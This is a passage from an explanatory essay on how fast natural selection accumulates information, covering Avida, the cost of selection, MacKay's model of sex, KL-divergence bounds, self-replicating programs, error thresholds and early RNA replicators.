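Lenski could revive his bacteria's ancestors but could not follow every mutation from parent to offspring. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues followed every mutation using Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population held up to 3,600 programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions, drawn from a set of 26, and could only copy itself.

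A program earned extra processing time if it performed any of nine logical operations on strings of ones and zeros. The simplest doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, which checks whether two strings match at each position, multiplied it by 32. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write took 19 instructions. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved the ability to perform EQU.

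In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. These populations tested more genotypes, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, but that was still a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of 50 instructions. But no particular intermediate step was necessary. When the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, including at least one for each choice of removed rewards.

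Fitness did not rise steadily in the successful lineages either. In the lineage studied most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th change to the program, and the earlier changes included many neutral ones and some harmful ones. The mutation just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had the resulting genotype. Reversing that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU eliminated the ability. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on an immediately preceding mutation that was harmful when it arose, so a process that accepted only improvements would have missed those three routes.

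Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment in favor of EQU by rewarding simpler operations that could be combined into it. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks complex features could not evolve at all. But the researchers chose in advance which operations to reward and by how much, so how often a comparable series of useful steps occurs in nature remains an empirical question.

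## How fast does selection put information into genomes?

In the Avida experiments, Lenski and colleagues decided in advance which operations counted as useful, so they could tell exactly when a program had performed one. Biochemists can likewise choose a function, estimate how rarely a random molecule performs it, and express that rarity in bits. Estimating how many such bits selection can add to a genome in one generation is harder. Published estimates range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits, and much of the disagreement is about the role of sexual reproduction.

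### Functional information

The biochemist Jack Szostak proposed functional information in 2003, and the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it in 2007. If *E*<sub>*x*</sub> is how well a molecule does some job *x*, its functional information is

*I*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>) = −log<sub>2</sub> *F*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>),

where *F*(*E*<sub>*x*</sub>) is the share of all possible configurations that do the job at least as well. This is Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power, with performance at the job as the ordering and a baseline in which every configuration is equally likely.

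In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak made trillions of proteins, each with 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for any that would bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. They estimated that about one random protein in 10<sup>11</sup> does so, which means ATP binding takes about 37 bits to specify. Specifying one exact sequence of 80 amino acids would take 346 bits. By that estimate, some 10<sup>93</sup> different sequences could bind ATP. A sample of 10<sup>11</sup> such proteins weighs less than two billionths of a gram, so blind search can find a simple function like this one if something makes the proteins.

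The result depends on how good the binding has to be. If only one binder in a thousand held ATP tightly enough for some purpose, requiring tight binding would add another 10 bits. The result also depends on which function the biochemist chooses. A protein that binds ATP and never releases it scores well on this test but could harm a cell. For a whole organism, nobody can count the configurations that work.

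The physicist Christoph Adami avoids that count by looking at the sequences a population actually contains. Mutation randomizes the sites in a genome that don't matter, while selection removes changes at the sites that do. For a genome of *L* sites, Adami's measure in bits is

*I* = 2*L* − (*H*<sub>1</sub> + *H*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *H*<sub>*L*</sub>),

where *H*<sub>*i*</sub> is the entropy of site *i*, a measure of how much it varies across the population. A site where everyone has the same base contributes 2 bits. A site split evenly between two bases contributes 1, and a site where all four bases are equally common contributes nothing.

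Adami's measure would equal functional information if it were calculated from the entropy of whole sequences and the population had spread evenly over all the sequences that work. Adding up sites one at a time can give a total that is too low or too high. Suppose two bases in an RNA molecule have to pair with each other. Only 4 of the 16 combinations pair properly, so the requirement is worth 2 bits, but each site on its own may show all four bases equally often and appear to contain no information. Conversely, a colony that has just grown from a single cell would score nearly 2 bits at every site, including those that do nothing, because its members haven't had time to diverge.

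### A law of increasing functional information?

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong and colleagues (2023) propose a law of nature based on Szostak's measure. They claim that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend the law to cover nonliving systems too. For a sand dune, the degree of function might be the smallest disturbance that would destroy it, so the most persistent dunes function best. Darwinian selection is then a special case that applies to things that replicate.

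Critics have objected that functional information depends on which function someone picks, and that nobody can calculate it for anything as complicated as a cell. Circularity is also a problem. If selection favours better performance at a fixed job, the survivors perform better, and better performers are by definition rarer among all possible configurations. The law makes a risky prediction only if somebody names the function beforehand. In the earlier example of bacteria that share a digestive enzyme, cells that make no enzyme take over, so functional information for digesting food falls even though selection has been at work throughout. Wong and colleagues could answer that selection favoured thrift instead, but then we learn the function only from the result. Even *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which adopts their term "selection for function", concedes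 that the word "function" may mislead.

The proposed law also gives only a direction, with no rate. For that, one has to go back to population genetics.

### The cost of replacing a gene

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes for a better version of a gene to replace a worse one. Suppose that the better version has a share *p* of the population, and that cells without it are less likely to survive by a small fraction *s*. In each generation selection kills about *s*(1 − *p*) of the population, and the share of the better version rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). The price of each unit of increase is therefore 1/*p*, and the total price from a starting share *p*<sub>0</sub> to complete replacement is

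ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>).

The total number of deaths needed for a better version of a gene to replace the old one (counting a failure to reproduce as a death) doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weak selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally longer. If the better version starts at one in a million, the deaths add up to about 14 times the size of the population. Haldane took 30 times the population size as typical for species with two copies of each gene. At that figure, if selection can remove a tenth of the population per generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations.

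In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura used this cost to estimate how fast selection adds information to genomes. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. A version with a starting share *p*<sub>0</sub> has a probability *p*<sub>0</sub> of taking over through drift alone, so its takeover adds log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>) bits. Dividing by Haldane's cost gives 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits per unit of cost, whatever the starting share. Kimura used a theoretical value of 0.199 for the cost per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> bits since the start of the Cambrian, which he put at 500 million years ago. At that rate, this total implies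 an average generation of about a year and a half.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit he first published in 1995, which says that the genetic information expressed in some part of an organism cannot grow faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on that part. Calculations of such limits usually assume large populations in which chance plays no role, and they count the deaths needed for each gene replacement separately. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a single death may remove the worse versions of many genes at once.

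### Twenty-five megabytes

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a simple version of the argument. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits. Yudkowsky put the realistic figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population.

Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much information a genome can hold. Harmful mutations have to leave the population as fast as they enter it, and he assumed that removing each one takes a death. A mutation that kills only one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes that death, so a trivial gene takes as many deaths to protect as a vital one. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10<sup>8</sup> per generation. At that rate, one bit of selection could protect at most 10<sup>8</sup>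 bases, or 25 megabytes, out of the 3 billion bases in the human genome. He inferred that nearly all DNA that looks like junk is junk.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that this confuses the amount of information supplied by selection with the amount of useful DNA. When a gene is copied by accident and the copy changes slightly, an organism may gain a whole working protein even though selection has supplied only a few bits. Yudkowsky accepted this as a point about speed, but replied that every useful base in the new gene still needs protection from copying errors.

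A more serious problem was that his own simulation did not produce the expected result. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote the program to run faster and gave it 1,000 organisms with 1,000 genes each. The organisms mated at random, and the better half of the offspring survived. With a 0.5% chance of damage per gene per generation, Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that selection can protect about 200 genes. In the simulation, about 947 stayed intact. When Wei Dai changed the mutation rate, the number of genes that selection could maintain varied with the inverse square of that rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the number. When a third commenter changed the program to asexual reproduction, the number was roughly a third as large and was inversely proportional to the mutation rate, as Yudkowsky had expected.

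Yudkowsky, in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, identifies the likely mistake. A single death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation leads to one death. Suppose that organisms carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The worse half carries about 108 each and the better half about 92, so killing the worse half lowers the average by about 8. In a sexual population, mating shuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the variation, so selection can lower the average again. Asexual survivors copy themselves, so only new mutations can restore the lost variation.

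Yudkowsky put a warning on the post and advised readers to cite older arguments instead of his calculation. He still thought it significant that the human genome has fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes and that nobody sees species gain thousands of bits per generation. Those observations may be sound, but they don't support the 25-megabyte figure.

### Sex and the square root of the genome

The physicist David MacKay had already worked out why sex makes such a difference, in the chapter "Why have sex?" of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2002). In his model, each organism has a genome of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of bits that match an ideal genome. Parents produce twice as many offspring as the environment can support, and the fitter half survives.

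In an asexual population, offspring differ from their parents only by mutation. Suppose that 75% of the bits are correct and that each offspring has *n* new mutations on average. Three mutations in four hit a correct bit and spoil it, while one in four repairs a wrong bit, so the average offspring loses *n*/2 correct bits. The mutations also create variation, and killing the worse half of the offspring gains back about √*n*. The net gain in correct bits per generation is

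√*n* − *n*/2.

This peaks at half a bit when there is one mutation per offspring and falls to zero when there are four. Genome size doesn't appear in the formula, so an asexual population with a longer genome has more sites to optimize but doesn't gain information any faster.

In a sexual population, each offspring takes every bit at random from one of its two parents. Shuffling does not lower the average, because on average the offspring have as many correct bits as their parents. But it does create a lot of variation. If a fraction *f* of the bits is correct, the gain per generation is about

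0.62 √(*G f* (1 − *f*)).

For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, the two kinds of population compare as follows.

| | Asexual | Sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Best gain per generation when 75% of bits are correct | 0.5 correct bits | about 2,700 correct bits |
| Mutations per offspring that cancel all progress at that point | about 4 | about 5,400 |
| Generations to get from half the bits correct to nearly all | about 100 million | about 25,000 |

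The asexual time assumes that the mutation rate is always optimal. If mutations can only damage genes, the sexual formula also predicts that about 940 genes stay intact in Wei Dai's simulation, close to the 947 he found.

Some of Yudkowsky's commenters were suspicious of MacKay's result because a correct bit is not the same as a bit of information. Wei Dai illustrated the difference with a puzzle. Alice has to guess the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and Bob, who has seen the answer key, can send her a single bit. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she will get about 54 right instead of 50. One bit of information adds about four correct answers because it makes each answer only slightly more likely to be right.

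The same thing happens when selection starts from random genomes. A sexual population with 10<sup>8</sup> bits gains about 3,100 correct bits in its first generation, but these add only about 0.3 bits of information. Each further correct bit adds more information as the genomes improve, and over 25,000 generations the population gains 10<sup>8</sup> bits of information, an average of 4,000 per generation. The asexual population averages one. A speed limit of about one bit per generation therefore roughly describes MacKay's asexual population but is far too low for his sexual one.

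The model's assumptions strongly favour sex. Every bit affects fitness by the same amount regardless of the others, the ideal genome never changes, and selection removes exactly the worse half. Neighbouring genes separate as easily as any others, whereas on real chromosomes they tend to be inherited together. The population also has to be much larger than √*G*, which is 10,000 here, or drift will eliminate many correct bits before selection can spread them. The assumption of random mating may instead work against sex. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a personal essay, criticises MacKay's model for this assumption because choosy mating could make evolution faster.

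The independence of the bits matters most. In the invented population with two genes, the two peaks were Ab, with a fitness of 1.2, and aB, with 1.1. If an Ab cell could mate with an aB cell and shuffle both genes, half of the offspring would be ab or AB, with fitnesses of 1.0 and 0.9. The offspring would average 1.05, compared with 1.15 for the parents. Sex makes selection much better at collecting genes that are useful alongside most other genes, but worse at keeping combinations of genes that work only together. According to Watkins's lecture slides, *Precision of adaptation*, sexual evolution can transmit far more information than asexual evolution, but using that capacity requires genomes that spread each trait over many genes.

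### Why faster search does not explain sex

Sex looks like the clearest case of a transition that improved evolution's search. But selection has no foresight, so that improvement can't be why sex first spread. In MacKay's model, much of the benefit goes to the population over thousands of generations. A gene for sex can gain from the good gene combinations it helps create, but recombination soon separates it from them.

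In animals, sex also has a large immediate disadvantage. A female that reproduces without a male can have all daughters, each able to bear young, whereas about half of a sexual female's offspring are sons. If both raise equally many offspring, the asexual line doubles in size relative to the sexual one each generation. The first sexual eukaryotes probably avoided this disadvantage, since single cells of equal size can fuse without either being male, but they still had to find a partner and break up genotypes that had just been good enough to survive.

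One proposed benefit of sex is that it removes harmful mutations efficiently, much as in Wei Dai's simulation. For this to outweigh the twofold cost of sex, each new organism must acquire more than one harmful mutation on average, and the mutations must do more damage together than they would separately. Keightley and Eyre-Walker (2000), in *Deleterious Mutations and the Evolution of Sex*, tested the first condition by estimating mutation rates in a range of animals. The estimates for species with short generations were far below one harmful mutation per generation, yet many of these species are sexual.

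Otto and Lenormand (2002) report that in theoretical models, selection often favours high rates of sex only under restrictive conditions. They suspect that this result is partly due to the models' assumptions, because many describe infinite, unstructured populations that don't interact with other species. In finite populations, useful mutations often arise in individuals that also carry harmful ones, and recombination can separate the two.

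*Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* attributes the origin of sex to the growth of genomes. Many bacteria take up stray pieces of DNA and swap them for the matching parts of their own. The ancestors of mitochondria released DNA into their hosts, whose genomes grew until swapping occasional pieces was no longer enough to maintain them. On this account, early eukaryotes began to recombine whole genomes for that reason, and faster adaptation was a side effect. The account also implies that sex did not replace a purely asexual world, so MacKay's comparison overstates how abrupt the change was.

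### Divergence from neutral evolution

Kimura's 0.29 bits and MacKay's thousands look irreconcilable, partly because they define information differently. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a definition that covers both cases. Imagine running evolution many times from the same start, once with selection and once with every variant equally fit. Let ψ(*u*) be the probability of outcome *u* with selection and φ(*u*) its probability without. The information that selection has accumulated is

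*D* = Σ ψ(*u*) log<sub>2</sub> [ψ(*u*) / φ(*u*)],

added up over all outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If selection always puts particular bases at *n* sites and leaves the rest random, *D* is 2*n* bits.

An outcome can be the state of a whole population, the genotype of one member, or that member's phenotype (its observable traits). Information about the phenotype cannot exceed information about the genotype, which cannot exceed information about the population. Any limit on how fast selection can accumulate information in a population therefore also limits how fast it can do so in genotypes and phenotypes.

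Hledík and colleagues prove such a limit. They measure the cost of selection by

*C* = Σ *x*<sub>*g*</sub> *w*<sub>*g*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *w*<sub>*g*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*g*</sub> is the share of genotype *g* and *w*<sub>*g*</sub> its relative fitness. The cost is zero if all genotypes are equally fit, and 1 bit if half the population has all the offspring. In each generation *D* can grow by at most *N* times the expected value of *C*, where *N* is the population size, or by twice that if selection affects the choice of both parents. The factor *N* arises because the next generation consists of *N* separate draws of a parent, each of which selection biases by *C* bits.

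In the hypothetical population of 1,000 cells, half ab and half aB, the cost is only 0.0016 bits, but the limit is 1.6 bits per generation. The population rarely reaches that limit. A single aB cell has about an 18% chance of taking over, compared with 0.1% if it had no advantage. Averaged over many repetitions, selection accumulates about 1.1 bits. If selection instead let only the aB cell reproduce, it would take over at once, yielding 10 bits at a cost of 10 bits, so the factor of 1,000 would disappear. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect is to make a variant take over faster, and the speed makes no difference once the variant has taken over. Kimura and Worden found such strict limits because their calculations left out chance, and so missed the gains that weak selection makes at little cost by slightly changing the odds.

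Sex at most doubles the limit, so its huge advantage in MacKay's model comes from bringing the population much closer to that limit. Half of the offspring survive in his model, so the cost of selection is 1 bit and the limit is at least *N* bits per generation. The asexual population gains only about one bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues found that recombination gives a similar advantage in maintaining information. They simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes under weak selection and free recombination, and selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Each gene accounted for less than a tenth of a bit. In larger simulations with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost. The error threshold also limits how much information a genome can keep despite copying errors, and it was most severe for the first replicators.

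With an effective population size of 10,000 and a selection cost of 0.03 bits, the limit for a sexual species is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. The environment may also have contained too little information. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that organisms cannot become more complex than the environment that selects them, so a population in a simple and constant environment would eventually have no more information to gain, however high its limit per generation.

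For measuring optimization power, the most useful part of this work is φ, the reference distribution, because it supplies the baseline missing from Yudkowsky's formula. Without a specified baseline, one resistant bacterium could score anything from 6.6 bits to millions. Hledík and colleagues use the standard model with recombination but without selection. When selection confines evolution to a set of outcomes that would otherwise have had a probability *p*, and doesn't change their relative probabilities, *D* equals −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, which is the optimization power of reaching the set. Life could not last long without selection, but φ can still serve as the baseline because the calculation doesn't require anyone to observe it.

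*D* also does not require outcomes to be ranked from worse to better. This is convenient, but it means that *D* measures only how much selection controls what happens, whether or not the result is any good. When cheats that make no enzyme take over a population and leave it with less food, selection has accumulated information, as it does when it builds an eye. *D* also compares each population with a version of itself that evolves without selection. Sex changes that neutral version too, so comparing *D* before and after the origin of sex leaves out any benefit that recombination brings without selection.

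Measuring *D* in nature is difficult because the history of life has happened only once, but biologists can sometimes get a lower bound from a single trait. They have put large numbers of random DNA sequences in front of genes in yeast and *E. coli* and recorded how active the genes became, which gives an estimate of φ for gene activity. If a healthy cell needs a gene's activity to stay within a range that only one random sequence in a thousand produces, selection must have supplied at least about 10 bits.

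## What did the first replicators, cells and the genetic code change?

MacKay's model assumes that organisms copy their genomes with few errors. The first replicators had no evolved enzymes to copy them accurately, so evolution had to start with poor copying and improve it. Biochemists can now study parts of this process with RNA in test tubes, and computer scientists can observe a rough counterpart in short computer programs.

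### Random sampling and cumulative search

Suppose exactly one RNA sequence of 45 bases can do some job. There are 4<sup>45</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, sequences of that length, so finding it by drawing sequences at random takes about that many draws on average.

A process like the climbing procedure described earlier, which changes one base at a time and keeps only improvements, needs far fewer trials if every correct base makes the molecule slightly better at the job. About 34 bases in a random starting sequence are wrong. While *k* of them are still wrong, a random change hits a wrong base with probability *k*/45 and replaces it with the right one of three alternatives with probability 1/3. The expected number of changes is therefore

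135 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/34) ≈ 556.

In nature, copying can carry each partial success into the next trial. But if a molecule with half the right bases does nothing, the first working sequence can arise only by chance.

### The start of selection

Yudkowsky's imagined replicator, with its 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of forming, would score 100 bits on his formula, although no process had optimized it. The measure *D*, from Hledík and colleagues, handles this case better because luck doesn't raise it. *D* stays at zero until some things leave more copies than others, so by this measure optimization starts with the first replicator.

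Stable molecules become more common than unstable ones even without copying, and some chemists call such processes chemical evolution. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, argues that evolution is much more effective when sequences replicate, because small differences build up over generations. If one molecule lasts 1% longer than another that forms equally often, it ends up 1% more common. If it instead makes 1% more copies per generation, it is about 21,000 times as common after 1,000 generations.

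Selection may still have begun gradually. An RNA strand can serve as a template for a complementary strand, and copying the complement reproduces the original sequence. This can happen without an enzyme, though slowly and with many errors. Higgs points out that such strands could evolve through differences in their physical properties, such as resistance to ultraviolet light, before any of them had a function.

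However, the first replicators may not have been able to pass on much information. Higgs's group simulated a proposed form of enzyme-free copying, in which overlapping fragments repeatedly separate, pair up again and grow by a base or two. Patterns of 12 to 20 bases could persist, but a 44-base pattern that encoded a small ribozyme (an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme) barely could, because fragments paired in the wrong places and scrambled the sequence. Nobody has clearly shown enzyme-free copying that continues for many generations.

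### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replication could start among random computer programs. They began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in an extension of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite parts of itself, and then split it in two again. No rule rewarded copying, but self-replicating programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

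Replicators took over about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off random mutation. In 1,000 runs stopped after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3, so a lucky starting population was not the usual cause. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Two years later the same Google team revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that detects a replicator directly, before it has spread, so they could count how many programs each method had to try to find the first replicator.

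| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, with the byte frequencies that interacting programs produce before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half instructions and half inactive bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

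Interaction was therefore only about six times better than the crudest random sampling, and worse than sampling from a well-chosen distribution. The earlier control with short runs didn't show this because it tested few programs. Over 16,000 rounds, 131,072 programs go through about 2 billion states. If replicators are as common in the 2024 version of the language as in the version tested in 2026, 2 billion random programs would include about 70 replicators.

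Small steps did not help either. When Knierim and colleagues changed each byte with a probability of 1 in 100 per step, without selection, they had to test 440 million programs, 15 times as many as when they tested an entirely new program each time. This is presumably because most steps retested nearly the same program.

Interaction did affect whether replicators spread. When the researchers prevented programs from combining copied pieces beyond a certain limit, replicators still appeared but did not take over. So blind search can account for the first replicator in this system, and selection for its spread. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found replicators by random search among programs in the language Lisp.

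How rare replicators are varies greatly between programming languages. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 rounds. That byte carries almost no information to pass on, but programs that copied whole strings soon evolved from it. In the very simple language SUBLEQ, where the shortest handwritten replicators are much longer, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise. The experiments therefore can't show how improbable the first replicator was on Earth.

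### The error threshold

A replicator that makes too many copying errors loses the improvements built up by selection. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before this happens.

Suppose that a sequence of *L* bases copies itself *σ* times as fast as any of its mutants, and that each base has a probability *u* of being wrong in the copy. A whole copy is then perfect with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>. If *x* is the original's share of the population, and mutations that restore the original are rare enough to ignore, its share in the next generation is

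*x*′ = *σ*(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> *x* / (*σx* + 1 − *x*).

When the original is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so its share grows only if *σ*(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> is greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *u*) is close to −*u* for small error rates, gives the error threshold:

*L* < ln *σ* / *u*.

With an error rate of 1%, a sequence that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants can persist only up to a length of 69 bases. A tenfold speed advantage raises the limit to about 230 bases, and a hundredfold advantage to about 460. Accuracy matters much more than speed, because cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a sequence ten times as long. The original sequence also becomes scarce well before the limit. With a tenfold advantage, it makes up 30% of the population at a length of 100 bases, 4% at 200, and 0% at 230.

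*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls an error rate of 1% quite optimistic for early replicators, and gives about 100 bases as the limit on genome length at that rate. A gene of that length could encode a protein of only 33 amino acids, which seems far too short for an accurate copying enzyme. A genome long enough to encode such an enzyme could not be maintained without accurate copying, a vicious circle that *Hypercycle* describes as Eigen's paradox.

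Harmless mutations raise the limit on length. If half of all mutations leave a molecule working as well as before, the maximum length doubles, because only the other half count. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* calculates that the gain is limited for plausible shares of harmless mutations. Ribozymes help more, because the same molecule serves as gene and enzyme and needs no protein. But until recently the ribozymes that could copy RNA were about 150 to 300 bases long. One of them copies 97.4% of bases correctly, and at that accuracy even a tenfold advantage would sustain a molecule of fewer than 90 bases.

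### A ribozyme of 45 bases

In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a much shorter copier. They started with about 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> random sequences and repeatedly selected those that could join RNA building blocks on a template. After 11 rounds they had three unrelated copiers. They mutated these, ran seven more rounds of selection, and trimmed the best one to 45 bases, which they named QT45.

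Three successes in that many sequences is one in 4 trillion, or about 42 bits. A sample of 4 trillion RNA molecules of 45 bases weighs about a tenth of a microgram, so blind search could plausibly find a copier if something produced the RNA. Gianni and colleagues estimate that only about one random sequence in 10<sup>16</sup> has QT45's fold, which would give their search about a 1-in-900 chance of finding it. They think many other folds can probably copy RNA too, which would make finding a copier less lucky.

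QT45 can carry out both halves of a replication cycle, but so far only in separate reactions. It made its complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 possible three-base pieces, and it made a copy of itself from selected pieces, including one of six bases. Each reaction took 72 days in partly frozen liquid at −7 °C and yielded about 0.2%. In the team's standard reaction mixture, about a third of the ribozymes would have decayed in that time. The ribozyme must fold to work but unfold to serve as a template, and it also tends to stick to its complement and stop working.

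The error threshold is a further obstacle. QT45 copied 94.1% of bases correctly when making its complement, and 10.9% of the full-length complements were perfect. To persist at that accuracy, it would have to copy itself more than nine times as fast as its mutants, even if copying the complement back into QT45 introduced no errors. When Gianni and colleagues modelled a population using the measured effects of mutations, working variants made up less than 0.5% of it at this accuracy and about 12% at an accuracy of 97.4%.

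No copying ribozyme has yet sustained its own replication. Higgs is therefore too generous in rating the evidence on these ribozymes as "Very Strong" and saying that they already do the jobs that the theory of an RNA-based origin of life requires. The ribozyme QT45 makes it much more believable that one could sustain itself, because it is short and has had only 18 rounds of selection.

### Hypercycles and parasites

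If no single molecule can be long enough to hold all the information, several short ones could share it. Five genes of 100 bases hold as much as one gene of 500. But genes that replicate separately compete, and the one that replicates fastest displaces the others. Eigen's solution was the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps the next to replicate and the last helps the first. No member can outgrow the rest for long, because its replication depends on the member before it.

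Szathmáry explains that a hypercycle can keep its members together but has no defense against parasites. A parasite is a mutant that replicates faster than the members that help it and doesn't help them in return. A parasite that gains 10% per generation on the member it exploits can go from a millionth as common to equally common in 145 generations. In a well-mixed pool, nothing stops it from spreading until the helpers die out.

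Parasites do less damage when molecules stay near where they formed, for example on a mineral surface. In a simulation by Higgs's group, ribozymes on a grid copied their neighbours into empty squares. Useful molecules ended up mostly beside other useful molecules, while parasites died out wherever no ribozymes were left to copy them. The ribozymes survived as long as no more than about 14% of copies were defective. When the program moved every molecule to a random square at each step, the ribozymes survived only if copying was perfect. For a ribozyme of 45 bases in which every error does harm, 14% corresponds to an error rate of 0.33% per base. QT45's rate is more than 15 times as high, although the limit depends on how fast molecules replicate and decay.

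A hypercycle may not be necessary when molecules stay in place. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* models surface-bound ribozymes that each help make the building blocks they all use. In the model, communities of these ribozymes evolved to be stable and highly resistant to parasites.

### Cells that compete as wholes

Membranes separate genes more completely than surfaces do. The stochastic corrector model, which Szathmáry helped develop in the 1980s, shows how this separation can protect slow replicators. Suppose a protocell needs equal numbers of two genes, A and B, but A replicates faster. Just before the cell divides, it has eight copies of A and four of B, and each daughter receives six of the twelve at random. About 24% of the daughters get three copies of each gene, a better balance than their parent had, while 3% get no B. If balanced cells grow and divide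 sooner, B can persist in the population even though A replicates faster inside every cell.

Selection among cells works well here because each cell contains few genes compared with the number of cells, has only one parent, and exchanges no genes with others. Cells differ because their genes are divided at random. Higgs reports that in simulations copiers can tolerate more errors in membrane-bound compartments than on surfaces, and that compartments make it easier to keep many kinds of ribozyme together. However, compartments restrain cheating without making copying more accurate, so a cell that needs ten working genes is still exposed to errors in all ten.

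Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, observed evolution with parasites in real droplets. They started with one kind of RNA, which encoded part of a virus's RNA-copying enzyme, and supplied the protein-making machinery of *E. coli*. They kept the mixture at 37 °C for five hours in tiny water droplets suspended in oil, then diluted it fivefold with fresh droplets and stirred it so that the droplets fused and split. They repeated this cycle 240 times.

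Some RNAs lost the gene for the enzyme and became parasites that used enzymes made by others. During the first half of the experiment, hosts and parasites rose and fell irregularly. In the last 50 or so rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted. One host's enzyme could copy all five. The other two hosts' enzymes mainly copied their own kind and one of the parasites, so the network was not a hypercycle. Two more runs started from round 76 also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, but with different mutations. When the researchers mixed one clone from each of the five final lineages, one host disappeared but the other four RNAs persisted for at least 22 rounds.

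Parasites may even have helped the network grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* used simulations to compare small networks, and found that two hosts and a parasite could persist under a wider range of conditions than three hosts. The experiment shows that selection can turn one replicator into several interacting ones, which together store more information. But it provides little evidence about how replication began, because the researchers supplied ribosomes and proteins that took much earlier evolution to produce.

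### What chromosomes changed

When a protocell's genes are not joined together, a daughter cell may not inherit all of them. If each gene has six copies before division and each copy goes to either daughter at random, a daughter has a 1/64 chance of getting no copy of a given gene. With 10 kinds of gene, about 15% of daughters lack at least one, and with 100 kinds, about 79% do. If the genes are joined into six identical chromosomes, only 1.6% of daughters lack any gene, however many kinds there are.

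A chromosome takes longer to copy than a single gene, which is a disadvantage inside the cell. Szathmáry reports that chromosomes can still spread in the stochastic corrector model, because they make it less likely that a daughter cell will lack an essential gene. They also end most of the competition within the cell, since linked genes replicate together and gain only if the cell does. Some genes still escape this constraint, such as transposons, which copy themselves into new places in the genome.

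Genes could have kept working after they were joined together. *Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* cites ribozymes that remain active within longer natural RNAs. The paper also suggests that early ribozymes might have joined RNAs at random, although no experiment has yet shown a ribozyme doing this without a template.

Chromosomes also changed which enzymes could evolve. When genes are not linked, a cell does better with a few inefficient enzymes that each do several jobs, because each extra gene is another one it could lose. Linking genes makes it possible to have many specialised enzymes. But selection can no longer act on each gene separately, so a useful mutation may disappear because of a harmful one beside it. A chromosome also has to stay intact, which makes accurate copying even more important.

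### What the genetic code changed

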